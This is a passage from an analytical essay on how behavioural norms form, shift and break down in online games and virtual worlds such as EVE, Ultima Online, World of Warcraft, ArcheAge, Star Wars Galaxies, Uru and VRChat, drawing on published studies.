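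Wilhelm2451 thinks that the company has a long history of ignoring the big alliances' representatives and that it "does what it feels like". Candidates still compete to join the advisory council elected by players, with 53 on the ballot in 2026, so it must seem worth something to them. But the council has no authority over company decisions such as layoffs, which affect what can happen in EVE. According to The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026), the company announced at the end of November that it would cut 25 jobs in Reykjavik.

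### Consent when the rules allow betrayal

Companies can answer that players agreed to all this by accepting the terms of service, which everyone must do before entering. In EVE, those terms allow behaviour that most games prohibit. Player-run corporations routinely plant spies in one another's ranks, and a well-executed scam earns the scammer prestige. It is unclear whether players who accept the terms have consented to a trusted friend emptying their corporation's account and disappearing.

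Players accept some risk in a general way when they agree to a game's terms, but those terms don't cover norms that form later. As Kou and Nardi report in *Governance in League of Legends* (2014), Suzor and Woodford see a tension between the static rules of online games and their norms, which are "contested and emergent, continuously shifting and evolving". Somebody who joined EVE in 2008 could not have agreed to what players would regard as fair play in 2013, because nobody knew what that would be. Kou and Nardi add that few players read or understand these agreements.

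The T20 scandal helps show the limits of what EVE's players had accepted. The evidence came from a spy who had read a rival's private forum, but players directed their anger at CCP, which runs the game. Spying was part of EVE and open to both sides, and anyone who played accepted that other players might betray them. They had not agreed to let CCP take sides, and no player could compete with a developer who handed out blueprints.

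Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, wrote vague rules, such as one telling players to show humility in victory, and let players decide what they meant, so that the rules could follow players' changing norms. From May 2011, if other players reported somebody often enough, an online system called the Tribunal compiled a case with chat logs from up to five matches. Experienced players volunteered to read the case and voted to punish or pardon. If a majority voted to punish, the offender received a suspension, which lasted one day for a first offence and could become permanent. A designer told Kou and Nardi that the company used the Tribunal partly to learn which behaviour players considered appropriate.

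Riot's players had no formal say in the rules, but they could judge other players, which EVE's advisory council could not. They cast more than 47 million votes in a year. Riot reported that 74 percent of those punished behaved better afterwards. That figure needs a comparison, because players enter the system when their behaviour is at its worst, and many would probably have calmed down anyway. Riot did not disclose how many people judged each case, and the judges could not discuss cases with one another.

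Kou and Nardi followed those discussions among players on the company's forum. In one thread, players discussed whether it was ever acceptable to leave a match early, which Riot's rule prohibited without mentioning exceptions. One player wrote that they would not report someone for abandoning a hopeless match of three against five, but that leaving as soon as the team was one player short was bad. If most judges had voted that way, the rule would have stopped applying to hopeless matches without Riot changing its wording.

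## Why do norms change in worlds that last for decades?

The players who judged cases in League of Legends could change what a rule meant by how they voted. In long-running worlds, norms have more often changed as a by-product of new code, a new way of measuring players, a new use for money or the like. Members also come and go, so a norm can change without anyone changing their mind.

### Ultima Online divides its world

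Ultima Online, a medieval fantasy game, opened in September 1997. Players could kill and rob one another almost anywhere outside the towns, and the designers expected them to do their own policing. In *So Let's Get Practical*, the lead designer, Raph Koster, explains that the game at first gave players no tools for this beyond safe towns. Some players organised anyway. Virtually Blind's *Justice in Ultima Online*, which summarises a 1998 law article, describes groups that confronted killers and told them to stop. It also describes one notorious killer who was told to change or be hunted down.

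These groups could not keep track of who had killed whom, so the designers made the software do it. According to *The Rise of POMG* (2024), a history of early online games, the name of anyone who committed five murders turned from blue to red, and computer-controlled guards attacked red characters who entered a town. Many killers were proud of their red names. Koster said that the most-wanted lists outside the guard stations became "a high-score table for player killers". The lists were accurate, but a bad reputation deters only people who care what others think of them, and the killers wanted to impress one another.

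Many newcomers left before they could join a militia. By October 1998 the company had sold about 200,000 copies but had only 90,000 subscribers. In 2000 it added a copy of the land, called Trammel, where players could attack only those who had agreed to fight. The original land stayed as dangerous as before.

Gordon Walton, the executive producer at the time, later defended the decision with some regret. In Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015), he says that killing was driving away more than 70 percent of new players and that Trammel doubled the number of players. MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online* adds that these new players left within 60 days of subscribing, and that the game's owner had been planning to shut it down in favour of a sequel.

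Safety probably had less effect than Walton's figures suggest. Crashes and slow connections also drove people away in the early years, and a second copy of the land doubled the space for building houses. The loss rate may also have been lower at first, because losing 70 percent of 200,000 buyers would have left only about 60,000 subscribers in 1998, plus recent joiners. Safety also did little to bring back people who had quit. About 5 percent of former customers returned to try the new version, and very few of them stayed.

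In Trammel, the code now protected residents from killers, as the militias had tried to do, so residents had little reason to organise. In the original land, the killers had lost most of their peaceful victims and had to fight one another. In *Is the future in smaller muds?*, a set of posts from early 2002, Koster compares the towns that players founded before and after the split. The earlier towns had "established social standards by dealing with the world and the way it worked", although most failed. The later ones thrived, but Koster saw them as "bunches of friends hanging out together".

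This comparison is an impression, not a count of towns, and it comes from a designer who had resisted separating the killers from everyone else. Koster also admits in *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling* that he searched everywhere for a way to let players police a large world and did not find one. It occurred to him only months after he left the company that players might have managed if they could have taken away a killer's ability to kill. A posse could kill a murderer, but the murderer then came back to life, so the militias lacked enough power to punish, which Long considers essential to informal order.

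So Trammel replaced an enforcement system that mostly did not work, but the change did not necessarily end disputes. Koster recalls that in text worlds with similar protections, players harmed one another by healing the monsters their victims were fighting.

### Strangers from another server

In World of Warcraft, the code changed norms by bringing players together. Its dungeons require groups of five, including a tank, who keeps the monsters' attention, and a healer. For years players had to find the other four among the few thousand people on their server, often by advertising in a chat channel, and then travel to the entrance. In December 2009 the game's owner, Blizzard, introduced the Dungeon Finder, which assembled groups automatically from several servers and teleported them inside.

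Eklund and Johansson (2013), in *Played and Designed Sociality in a Massive Multiplayer Online Game*, recorded 30 dungeon runs with groups that the group-finding tool had put together. Players left partway through without a word, often just after the group had died, and nobody commented. Eklund and Johansson had expected to find a norm against leaving early. The researcher met 136 other players, whereas thirty full groups would have contained 120, so about 16 were replacements, or roughly one for every two runs.

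In one run, the first two tanks left immediately and the third left after the first boss. The healer then claimed an item that was useless to a healer, won it and left too. A player who had wanted the item typed "ninja" and quit. The norm against ninja looting had survived, since the player still had a word for the offence, but the player could no longer do anything about it. Six players whom Eklund and Johansson interviewed recalled that people used to complain to an offender's guild leader, who often expelled the offender. Such complaints have little effect when the guild is on another server.

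The tool also weakened rewards for good conduct. One of the six said that players used to add a good tank to their friends list and invite that person again, but now the tank would be on a different server. The same player said that people saw no reason to get to know one another in a group that would split up after fifteen minutes.

However, all 30 recordings date from after the change, so the evidence of earlier behavior comes from memory and older studies. The six interviewees belonged to one guild, and guild members have less need of a tool for finding strangers. Dungeons had also become quicker and easier, which would have made the other players matter less even if they all came from one server. Many people on the official forum welcomed the tool. Players on thinly populated servers could finally find groups, and others were glad to stop spending hours waiting for one. Some people praised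 the tool and complained about the atmosphere in the same post.

In 2019 Blizzard released World of Warcraft Classic, a re-creation of the early game, and in 2022 it prepared to add Wrath of the Lich King, the expansion that had originally introduced the Dungeon Finder. PC Gamer's *Wrath of the Lich King is where WoW Classic starts diverging* reports that the company left the tool out because it wanted players to keep running into the same people. GamesRadar+'s *WoW Wrath Classic's lack of dungeon finder* describes a player whom a group turned away for lacking top-tier equipment, though the expansion had only just come out. This is only one complaint, but it suggests that players did not automatically return to the old way of judging people when the old way of forming groups came back. Blizzard restored the tool in October 2023, according to its *Wrath of the Lich King Classic Patch Notes*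 (2023).

### Meters and public logs

Players had been developing numerical ways to judge strangers for years. Eklund and Johansson mention Gear Score, a player-made add-on that rated people by their equipment. Blizzard later added a similar measure to the game. Damage meters measure performance by ranking the members of a raid by the total damage or healing each has done.

Players who care about efficiency can still be sociable. Eklund and Johansson cite the sociologist T. L. Taylor's 2003 research on "power gamers", which found that even players devoted to advancement relied heavily on their social networks, because they could rarely advance alone. Mark Chen did ethnographic research with a World of Warcraft guild to learn how a guild's norms help people cooperate in social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Damage meters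 can create such dilemmas, because a raid also needs people to do things that the meters do not count.

*Something We Loved That Was Taken Away* (Crenshaw, LaMorte and Nardi, 2017) follows one group of players as this happened. From April 2015 to February 2016, the researchers studied Nostalrius Begins, a private server where fans had recreated the original World of Warcraft. Many players went there to find the community they remembered. The researchers joined a small, friendly raiding guild that they call Roasted Quail, whose members often logged on just to talk.

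In December 2015 the guild defeated the last boss then available. Its leaders then set out to kill each boss faster. They merged with another guild to form "Impetus". The new guild had 70 to 80 raiders for 40 places and chose among them using RealmPlayers, a website that ranked players and guilds from uploaded records of their fights. One member said the leaders didn't want people "to feel safe and secure". A married couple who had joined the server to spend time together were regularly separated because the husband got a place in the raid and the wife did not.

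The rankings also made people play worse. RealmPlayers did not count the use of abilities that remove harmful spells from other players. A mage who spends ten seconds of a three-minute fight on this does about 5 percent less damage but keeps another player alive. Many players stopped using such abilities. Others kept attacking after the raid leader had told everyone to stop, which sometimes got all 40 raiders killed. Hoping to improve the guild's ranking, the leaders removed members' secondary characters from the guild, so members could not use guild chat while playing them. By the end of the study, about half of Roasted Quail's original core had left the guild or the server.

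Crenshaw and colleagues attribute the change to neoliberalism, meaning a culture in which people learn to treat one another as competitors and to measure everything. This does not explain the timing, because the same people had lived in the same culture during Roasted Quail's friendly months. But in December they ran out of bosses, which left speed as the main remaining challenge, and then a merger gave them twice as many raiders as places. Neoliberal values might explain why the leaders chose rankings over taking turns, for example. But the study covers two overlapping North American guilds and includes interviews with eight players, so it provides no comparison with people from a different culture.

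### The old game with new players

World of Warcraft Classic repeated this experiment on a far larger scale. In August 2019, Blizzard released the game as it had existed in 2006, with as few changes as possible. If code determined norms, Classic's players should have behaved roughly as players did in 2006. A difference in behavior would mean that the players or their circumstances had changed.

By most accounts, Classic players did behave differently. Blizzard Watch observes that they often finish new content as soon as it comes out, and that Blizzard made one raid harder partly for this reason. In PC Gamer's *How the WoW Classic team decides what to change*, the engineer Nora Valletta says the system of ranks for fighting other players was at first identical to the original, but players formed whole groups to boost one another and it became almost "a popularity contest". The developers changed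 the code so that people with jobs and children could compete too.

Players' feelings about the game's world may also have differed. *Returning to Azeroth*, a survey of 306 World of Warcraft players, measured their "sense of place" in that world. Players who felt more strongly that they were in the company of others scored higher, but current Classic players scored lower overall. Players may find an old world less absorbing when they know it well, or Classic may have attracted people who were less attached to that world to begin with.

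Fifteen years of new habits may explain some of the difference in behaviour, but several other things had changed too. Players in 2019 knew how to beat every boss before they met it, and the players of 2004 might have rushed just as much with the same guides. The code also differed slightly from the original release, since it included Blizzard's adjustments up to 2006. Crenshaw and colleagues note that the original game had some tools for tracking performance, but nothing as detailed as RealmPlayers. The players had changed as well. The Ringer (2019) mentions Asmongold, who had played the original as a high school student and returned as a 29-year-old streaming star. Streaming audiences affected whole servers. *The Popularity of Faerlina US*, a study based on interviews and participant observation, found that one American server owed much of its popularity to the people who streamed from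 it.

Classic is therefore good evidence that code alone does not determine a world's norms, but it is hard to tell from Classic what else does. Comparing veterans with newcomers could help. Nostalrius had teenage players too young to have played the original. If similar newcomers to Classic rushed as much as the veterans did, then guides, meters and the wider gaming culture would explain more of the rushing than the veterans' accumulated habits would.

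### Raids that sell their loot

Classic's players also changed how they divided loot. Unlike gold, the game's currency, a guild's Dragon Kill Points are worthless outside the guild. In a "GDKP" (gold dragon kill points) raid, players bid gold for each item, and the organiser divides the proceeds among everyone at the end. If a 25-player raid's items sell for a total of 10,000 gold, each player receives 400. Someone who bought a sword for 3,000 has in effect paid 2,600 for it, and someone who bought nothing gains 400.

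These auctions suit a world where players are strangers and easily replaced. Players can get a sword without attending for months first, and the payment at the end gives them a reason to stay, which the groups Eklund and Johansson observed lacked. For the same reasons, players have less need for a guild.

Auctions also reward anyone with a lot of gold, however they got it. Some players pay real money for gold from sellers who collect it with bots, which are characters controlled by a program. This is against the rules, and many long-standing players despise it, but a buyer can spend the gold at an auction on the best equipment in the game. The other raiders get a share of that gold, so they benefit even if they would never buy gold themselves.

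On 8 February 2024, Blizzard banned the auctions in Season of Discovery, a version of Classic with new abilities and challenges. PC Gamer's *WoW's experimental ban on 'GDKP' raids in Season of Discovery* describes the auctions as central to the community by then. Blizzard's *GDKP in Season of Discovery* describes the ban as a test prompted by player feedback. In reply, one player who said they had never bought gold called it the worst decision ever. Another asked why Blizzard had banned the auctions but ignored the hundreds of bots they recalled seeing in the same dungeon for almost a year. According to Mein-MMO's *WoW prohibits trading loot for gold*, players thought of a way around the rule within a few minutes.

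Blizzard later extended the ban to newly opened Classic servers. In a statement quoted in GameLeap's *Fresh WoW Classic and Hardcore Servers Will Ban GDKPs*, it cited concerns that the auctions were eroding guilds and said that feedback had been largely positive and matched its internal findings. Some of the players who most liked the auctions had probably stopped playing on those servers, so later feedback would have been more favourable whether or not the ban was working. Outsiders also cannot check the internal findings.

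In January 2026 Blizzard confirmed that the ban would continue on its Anniversary servers. GamesRadar+'s *These people are just delusional* reports that players there may still sell services for gold, unless the business is "non-traditional". Whether a service is allowed therefore depends on custom, but Blizzard decides which customs count as traditional. Fans of the auctions could reasonably argue that the auctions had become traditional too.

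### Norms still forming in social virtual reality

Social virtual reality is new enough that researchers can watch people argue about basic manners. *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment* (2025) cites earlier findings that unclear norms are a major reason why users feel harassed, since one person's fun may violate another's space. Room labels show a room's theme or popularity, but not how the people inside expect visitors to behave. The paper explores three remedies: stating a room's norms, encouraging bystanders to step in, and giving each user a "personal bubble". The bubble separates people by code, as Trammel did, but only when the user switches it on.

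A survey in *Private Chat in a Public Space of Metaverse Systems* (2025) asked why people felt uncomfortable talking to strangers in public parts of VRChat. Ten of the 21 respondents chose "cultural or social norms", more than chose fear of judgment or lack of privacy. This answer could mean that they disliked the norms or that they were unsure what the norms were.

Comedians who perform in social virtual reality have had to work out norms for their audiences. *Punchlines Unbound* (2026) reports that trolls disrupted their shows, as did well-meaning people who did not know the custom and wandered onto the stage or talked over the performer. The rules of a physical comedy club did not always help. Performers and regulars gradually developed shared norms by dealing with repeated disruptions, and passed on what they learned across platforms.

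*To Tango or to Disentangle?* (2026) found that many adults in VRChat spent most of their time in private rooms for safety, privacy and company. One of its ethnographers, who studied VRChat from January to September 2022, started in public lobbies and moved towards private communities, as did many of the people interviewed. The ethnographer, who is Black, was disturbed by how users stigmatised Black avatars, and looked for private groups partly to reduce the risk of harassment. These users divided the world themselves, without developers adding a separate area like Trammel in Ultima Online. The harm may be similar, because newcomers have fewer people to learn from when experienced adults leave the public rooms.

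### Who chose these changes?

The comedians come closest to having chosen their norms, because they knew what problem they were trying to solve and could discuss it with the people who kept coming back. Ultima Online's players instead chose where to live after the company divided the world. Those who moved to Trammel wanted to be safe, and didn't need to consider what would happen to the militias they left behind.

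Nobody seems to have intended for players to stop talking in World of Warcraft's dungeons. Players wanted to find groups faster, and Blizzard wanted to help them. Each person who used the group-finding tool saved time, and the loss of reputation became apparent only once most people were using it. The gold auctions also spread through voluntary bargains, but their effects on guilds reached players who had never taken part in an auction.

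Some of Impetus's officers suggested that the guild stop recording its raids, but others replied that "people are going to record anyway". This was probably true, since players with high rankings wanted to keep them, and one person's upload was enough to publish the figures for all 40 players, including those who chose not to record.

A host can reverse a change that nobody chose, but it then has to decide whose wishes to follow. When Blizzard left the Dungeon Finder out of Wrath Classic, the interviewer in Shacknews' *WoW Wrath of the Lich King Classic interview* described the community as evenly split. Clayton Stone, a production director, later told PC Gamer that a very vocal part of the community had demanded the tool from the beginning, and that restoring it had seemed to benefit the most players.

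## What happens to norms when a community breaks up or its world closes?

Players who disliked Blizzard's decisions still had the game and, in most cases, a guild where they could argue about it. But guilds often break up, and sometimes a whole world closes. Players then have to decide whether to stay together, and a norm that depended on what they expected of one another may disappear even if nobody has stopped believing in it.

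### How long guilds last

Guilds, like Minecraft servers, usually don't last long. *From Tree House to Barracks* (Williams et al., 2006) cites earlier log research which found that about 21 percent of the guilds on a World of Warcraft server at any given time had disappeared a month later. If every guild faced that risk every month, half would be gone within about three months and 6 percent would last a year.

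The risk is uneven. In Nick Yee's survey of players, *The Demographics of Guilds*, 64 percent had been in their guild for a year or less, but about a quarter had been in theirs for more than two years. A survey of current members overrepresents guilds that have lasted.

In *Predicting Group Stability in Online Social Networks*, Patil, Liu and Gao tried to identify the guilds most at risk of losing members, using records from three World of Warcraft servers between November 2010 and May 2011. The average guild lasted about 83 days, but this figure is too low because the records covered only 188 days, and even a guild that had existed for years was counted as lasting no longer than that. The researchers called a guild "shrinking" if it would lose at least 15 percent of its members over the next four weeks. Older and larger guilds shrank less often, as did guilds with a wider mix of character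 types and those whose members spent more time playing together. How much members had played before joining made no difference.

Each factor had a weak relationship with shrinking. The strongest correlation, with a guild's age, was −0.15. A program that combined 16 factors classified 85 percent of cases correctly on one server, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. The 85 percent figure may overstate how well the program would do with unfamiliar guilds. The data included a snapshot of each guild every four days, so the researchers may have tested the program on one snapshot of a guild after training it on a nearly identical one.

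*The life and death of online gaming communities* (Ducheneaut, Yee and colleagues, 2007) used more than a year of data from five servers to examine how guilds were structured. Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *Rise and Fall of Online Game Groups*, summarise its advice as expanding a guild while dividing it into small subgroups with a balance of classes and levels. This makes sense because a dungeon group of five needs a tank and a healer whatever the guild's size.

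Kang, Lee and colleagues also followed guild members for about 80 days in a test version of ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game. Of 6,197 members, 1,759 left a guild at least once, and the researchers conclude that players care more about profit than loyalty. But they saw some subgroups move together to an allied guild for a castle siege and return together afterwards. Those players may have been loyal to the few people they moved with, in which case their shared norms could survive a change of guild.

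### Why groups break up

For *Social Interaction in Online Multiplayer Communities*, Siitonen (2007) spent a year in two communities in the online game Anarchy Online and interviewed 15 players with experience of various games. Siitonen found that members often became aware of a norm only through a conflict over it. For example, everyone in a guild may agree that members should be committed, then discover that one of them means three evenings a week and another means helping out when asked.

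In a community that Siitonen calls Alpha, a member who had given the others money demanded a leadership position and threatened to resign. The others tried to calm him down, then let him leave. Other conflicts ended better. In one, a player called Razielle accused a teammate, Colawer, of being kind in the guild's chat channel but ignoring her in the team. Others vouched for Colawer, and one suggested that Razielle might have muted him. She had muted him by clicking the wrong button, and within ten minutes she was on her way back to the team.

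Alpha, an EverQuest II guild, broke up after its leader lost interest in running it. He said he wanted to gain experience in another community, though one member suspected he just wanted more competitive play. The others could not persuade him to stay or to share the leadership, and only a few of them were online when the guild ended. *Death of a guild, birth of a network* (2014) attributes the importance of continuous leadership partly to the game's code, which gives guild leaders most of the formal power.

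According to Siitonen, success can also endanger a community, because members who have reached one goal may be unable to agree on another. One interviewee knew a group that had lasted four to six years and did not take the game too seriously, and others that had split up after losing their first match.

When a guild dissolves, its members lose the officers who enforced its rules and any loot points they had saved. Most of them can join another guild, and the vast majority of players Williams and colleagues interviewed had been in a guild before their current one. A norm that many guilds share, such as the one against ninja looting, is therefore barely weakened when one guild dissolves. A custom peculiar to that guild is likely to survive only if enough of its former members end up together.

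### A world with a known end date

Members of a guild seldom know when it will end. If they did, game theory suggests that they might stop cooperating long before that date. The reasoning, known as backward induction, starts from the last day. Suppose the two veterans at the gate, in a world without a norm against killing beginners, learn that it will close in ten days. On the tenth day, neither has any reason to preserve the other's goodwill, so both kill beginners. On the ninth, both know that they will kill on the tenth whatever happens, so sparing beginners gains them nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so both kill beginners from the first day, although both would have been better off if they had spared them throughout.

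For this to work, each veteran must be certain that the other veteran reasons the same way and cares only about the gains. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt can keep cooperation going until near the end. Suppose each veteran gets 3 points on a day when both spare beginners and 1 point on a day when both kill them. If only one kills, the killer gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. One veteran thinks the other is either a committed killer or someone who will spare beginners until betrayed and then kill every day.

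She can kill beginners from the start, or she can spare them until the last day unless the other player kills first. If the other player always kills, she loses 1 point by waiting, because she earns nothing on the first day. If the other player spares beginners until betrayed, waiting earns her nine days at 3 points and a final day at 5, or 32 in all, compared with 14 for killing from the start. Waiting could therefore gain her 18 points or lose her 1, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the other player will spare beginners is better than 1 in 19. With only two days left, she could gain 2 points or lose 1, and the chance must be better than 1 in 3. Players with modest trust in one another could therefore spare beginners for most of a world's life and start killing them in its last days.

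*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied players who knew when their virtual world would end. ArcheAge's fourth closed test ran from 8 December 2011 to 20 February 2012, after which the company deleted every character and possession. The researchers obtained about 275 million records of actions by 81,174 players. The game permitted some killing between players but penalised killing a character of one's own race as murder.

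The ratio of murders to permitted killings started high, fell, and then rose again in roughly the last third of the test. Kang and colleagues suspect that some players turned to murder as the penalties lost their meaning. However, players fought one another less after the fifth week, so the ratio could have risen without any increase in murders. Among the 334 players who committed at least one murder in the last two weeks, the researchers did find one cluster who murdered much more often than before. The 334 were only 0.4 percent of everyone who had taken part, though their share of those still playing must have been higher.

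More commonly, players stopped improving their characters. Kang and colleagues compared each player's last day with that player's earlier average and counted an activity as unusual if it differed by more than two standard deviations. Questing and levelling up were among the activities that fell most consistently, presumably because a stronger character would be useless the next day. Players who stayed to the end also sent more mail, exchanged more items and formed more parties. The words people used in public chat mostly stayed around 5.4 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and guild chat became slightly happier.

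Players who quit before the end behaved differently on their last day. The table ranks activities by how likely they were to rise above a player's usual level.

| Activity | Rank among those who stayed | Rank among those who left early |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving mail | 1 | 2 |
| Sending mail | 2 | 1 |
| Producing items | 4 | 5 |
| Deleting a character | outside the top ten | 3 |
| Killing other players | 48 | 6 |

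Neither group could be penalized after its last day, so the unravelling argument doesn't explain the difference between them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early leavers had lost their loyalty to the game. Those who stayed were leaving at the same time as everyone else, and may have preferred to spend the day with friends. Some early leavers may instead have quit because they had killed someone and faced a penalty, and some may not have known that it was their last day.

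A beta test is weak evidence of how people behave when they lose a world they have lived in for years. ArcheAge's testers knew from the start that they would lose everything, and some had probably been through one of the three earlier tests. They could also expect to play again, because another closed test, an open one and the full release followed. Anyone who killed a friend's character in February might have to face that friend in the next test. Residents of an old world may have no chance to play together again. They might behave worse than the testers out of anger, or better because they care more about one another, as the attachment behind LambdaMOO's vote against closing suggests.

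### A redesign from above

A company can also destroy a way of life while keeping the world open. Star Wars Galaxies, an online game based on the films, opened in 2003. Players could become tailors, dancers and architects as well as soldiers, and they founded towns and elected mayors. By design, fighters recovered from battle in cantinas while dancers and musicians performed, which gave very different players a reason to meet.

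In November 2005 the operator, Sony Online Entertainment, released an overhaul called the New Game Enhancements, less than two weeks after announcing it. It replaced more than thirty professions with nine and made combat faster and more like a shooting game. An executive at LucasArts, the film company's games division, said that people should get to be Han Solo or Luke Skywalker rather than Uncle Owen, the moisture farmer. Many players had been content with ordinary roles like Owen's, and a lot of them quit.

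Role-players had good reason to prefer ordinary lives, because they came to act out stories with other characters. For *Virtual Identity as Practice*, Sveinsdottir (2008) spent nine months with a role-playing community in Freetown, the thesis's name for a player-run town on a remote planet. Its members wrote long storylines and kept what a character said separate from what the player said. They had written guidelines for talking out of character, and used a web forum and instant messages as well as the game. They also distinguished fights that the game's mechanics decided from "emote fights", which players acted out in typed descriptions.

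Much of this could survive a change to the combat code. The company could alter what a blaster did, but the players still decided who won an emote fight, and they could talk on their forum even when they were not playing. Losing other players was harder to make up for. If the tailor's customers cancel their subscriptions and nobody comes to watch the dancer, those who remain may still know the customs but have too few people to practise them with.

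Sveinsdottir set out to study identity rather than the overhaul, and nine months in one town could not show how role-players fared across the whole game. The thesis suggests that the ties among Freetown's members extended beyond Star Wars Galaxies, since Sveinsdottir thanks them and hopes to meet most of them in another online game soon. Other groups that formed in Star Wars Galaxies later settled in new worlds.

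Sony closed Star Wars Galaxies in December 2011. Volunteers have written software, SWGEmu, that re-creates the game as it was before the changes of 2005. Players who return as dancers can perform in the old cantinas again, but they may not know anyone in the audience.

### Uru's players find new homes

Uru: Ages Beyond Myst was a puzzle game about the ruins of an underground civilisation, the D'ni. Its maker, Cyan Worlds, ran a trial online version and closed it in February 2004 with a few days' notice to players. Celia Pearce, a game designer and researcher, then spent 18 months with a group of players called the Gathering of Uru and described them in her book *Communities of Play* (2009).

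Most of Uru's players had known the online version for only a few months, about as long as ArcheAge's test lasted. Many still grieved when Uru closed, and they called themselves refugees. People can therefore mourn a world that lasted only months, though Uru's players had expected their world to continue, and many had loved the earlier Myst games for a decade.

Much of the group moved to There.com, a social world where people talked, drove vehicles and designed goods, and a smaller number settled in Second Life. They kept their name and their leaders. Uru had no combat or score, and its players were used to exploring together and helping one another with puzzles. They continued to value this more than competition. They also kept D'ni symbols and thought of themselves as Uru people living somewhere else.

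The new software changed what members could do with this identity. In There, the company had to approve the items that residents designed, so members added Uru-style objects and buildings piece by piece. They also used There's dune buggies, which Uru lacked, to play a kind of polo. Second Life let residents build much more freely, and the group re-created whole areas of Uru. Members kept inventing things together, but what they invented depended on the tools each world gave them.

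Some residents of There resented the large group that had arrived all at once and slowed down the software, and a few harassed the newcomers. The group had to move more than once before it settled on an island of its own. Norms that help a group stay together can make it hard for outsiders to join. Williams and colleagues heard newer guild members complain about cliques that had played another game together.

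Pearce began the fieldwork after Uru had closed, so the account of how members behaved there relies heavily on their memories. The account also covers a group that stayed together. Players who drifted away separately would have been much harder to find, and they may have kept few of Uru's customs.

Groups that move to a new world soon include many members who joined after the move. In *The Demographics of Guilds*, 26 percent of respondents said that their guild had existed in an earlier game. Of these, 56 percent had moved with the guild and 44 percent had joined in the current game, so the newer members had to learn any customs from the old world second-hand. The Gathering of Uru could have returned later in 2004, when Cyan let players run Uru on their own servers. Members visited, but the group kept its home in There.

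## Do virtual worlds change what their residents value?

A guild that moves to a new game can keep its name and leaders even if nearly half of its members joined after the move. If those newcomers care less about helping strangers than the founders did, the guild's average opinion shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether a virtual world changes its residents' values, researchers therefore have to separate changes in individual residents' values from changes in who the residents are.

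### Conversion, exit and entry

Suppose researchers survey everyone in a world twice, a few years apart, and ask how strongly they approve of helping strangers, on a scale from 0 to 10. Call the community's average M0 in the first survey and M1 in the second. Some residents, the stayers, answer both times. Their average is S0 at first and S1 later, and s is their share of the later population. Everyone else in the second survey is a newcomer, and the newcomers' average is N1. Then:

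M1 − M0 = s(S1 − S0) + s(S0 − M0) + (1 − s)(N1 − M0)

The first term is conversion, the part of the change due to stayers changing their views. The second is selective exit, which matters only if the people who left differed from those who stayed. The third is entry, which matters if newcomers differ from the original community. The equation holds for any numbers because M1 is the weighted average sS1 + (1 − s)N1, and the other terms on the right sum to −M0.

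In an invented example, a world has 100 residents whose average approval of helping strangers is 7.0. Sixty leave and 60 newcomers arrive. The 40 who stay average 7.5 in the first survey and 7.4 in the second, while the newcomers average 4.0.

| Source of change | Calculation | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 0.4 × (7.4 − 7.5) | −0.04 |
| Selective exit | 0.4 × (7.5 − 7.0) | +0.20 |
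| Entry | 0.6 × (4.0 − 7.0) | −1.80 |
| Total | | −1.64 |

The average falls from 7.0 to 5.36. The people a long-standing resident has known for years still care about strangers almost as much as they ever did, though she might complain that people have stopped caring. The departures even raised the average slightly, since the 60 who left had averaged about 6.7.

Player turnover could produce many of the changes that residents notice. If hostile players leave early, as they did in Pardus, a world can become friendlier even if no individual player becomes kinder. World of Warcraft Classic included both veterans and people who had never played the original, so its hurried raids do not show that the veterans' priorities had changed.

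The conversion term can also mislead, because it measures how much the stayers moved the community's average, not how much they themselves changed. If their approval of helping strangers fell by three points but they made up only 5 percent of the later population, the term would be −0.15. The stayers' own change, S1 − S0, is more useful for judging whether a world changes its residents.

Even that figure omits newcomers who changed after they arrived. If the 60 newcomers had averaged 5.0 on their first day and dropped to 4.0 by the second survey, then 0.6 of the 1.8 points attributed to entry in the table would be conversion. Researchers can detect this only by questioning people as they arrive. Even if the stayers did change, the virtual world may not have caused it, since people also grow older, change jobs and read the news.

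### What people say has changed in them

The most direct evidence of conversion comes from residents who say that a world has changed them, and ethnographers are well placed to collect these accounts. Morgan describes Tom Boellstorff's *Coming of Age in Second Life* as the first full ethnographic book on life in a graphical virtual world. Boellstorff, an anthropologist, did his research entirely inside Second Life. He argued that online communities develop their own social and economic settings, and that researchers should try to understand how these influence people's lives online.

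Suppose a resident tells an ethnographer using Boellstorff's method that Second Life has made her more generous. The ethnographer can watch how she treats beginners and learn what her neighbours count as generosity. But he did not know her before she joined, so he has to rely on her memory of her earlier self. She may have joined after a divorce or an illness that would have changed her anyway. Residents who felt the place had made them worse, or had done nothing for them, may have left before he arrived. And if he meets her only through her avatar, he can't tell whether she is more generous to anyone offline. The method suits the study of a culture in its own setting, but it does not provide the comparison needed to establish what caused a personal change.

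Morgan kept a field diary from the first days in Entropia, so this account avoids the problem of memory. Coming to see virtual jeans as worth real money could be a change in values, but Morgan may have always cared about clothes and only learned what they meant in Entropia. Hunting raises the same difficulty. Players consider it rude to shoot an animal that someone else is already shooting, and they scold offenders in the public chat. Morgan compares the offence to jumping a queue. A newcomer who learns to leave other people's animals alone has acquired a new norm, but probably already believed that pushing in is unfair.

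Bonnie Nardi and her colleagues studied Roasted Quail, the friendly World of Warcraft guild that became preoccupied with rankings. The decomposition suggests that the guild could have become more competitive through entry and exit alone, since new raiders arrived through the merger and many of the original members left. Its leaders did choose speed over companionship, which looks more like conversion, but they may always have wanted to compete and had no reason to show it while there were still bosses to defeat. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask members what they cared about before the last boss died, and then ask the same people again afterward, including those who had left.

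### The Proteus effect

Experiments can give better evidence about causes because researchers decide which experience each participant has. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University tested whether an avatar's looks change its user's behaviour. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes how they gave each participant an attractive, neutral or unattractive avatar to study in a virtual mirror for about a minute. People with attractive avatars then stood closer to another person in the virtual room and disclosed more about themselves. This influence of an avatar's appearance on its user is called the Proteus effect, after the Greek god who could change his shape.

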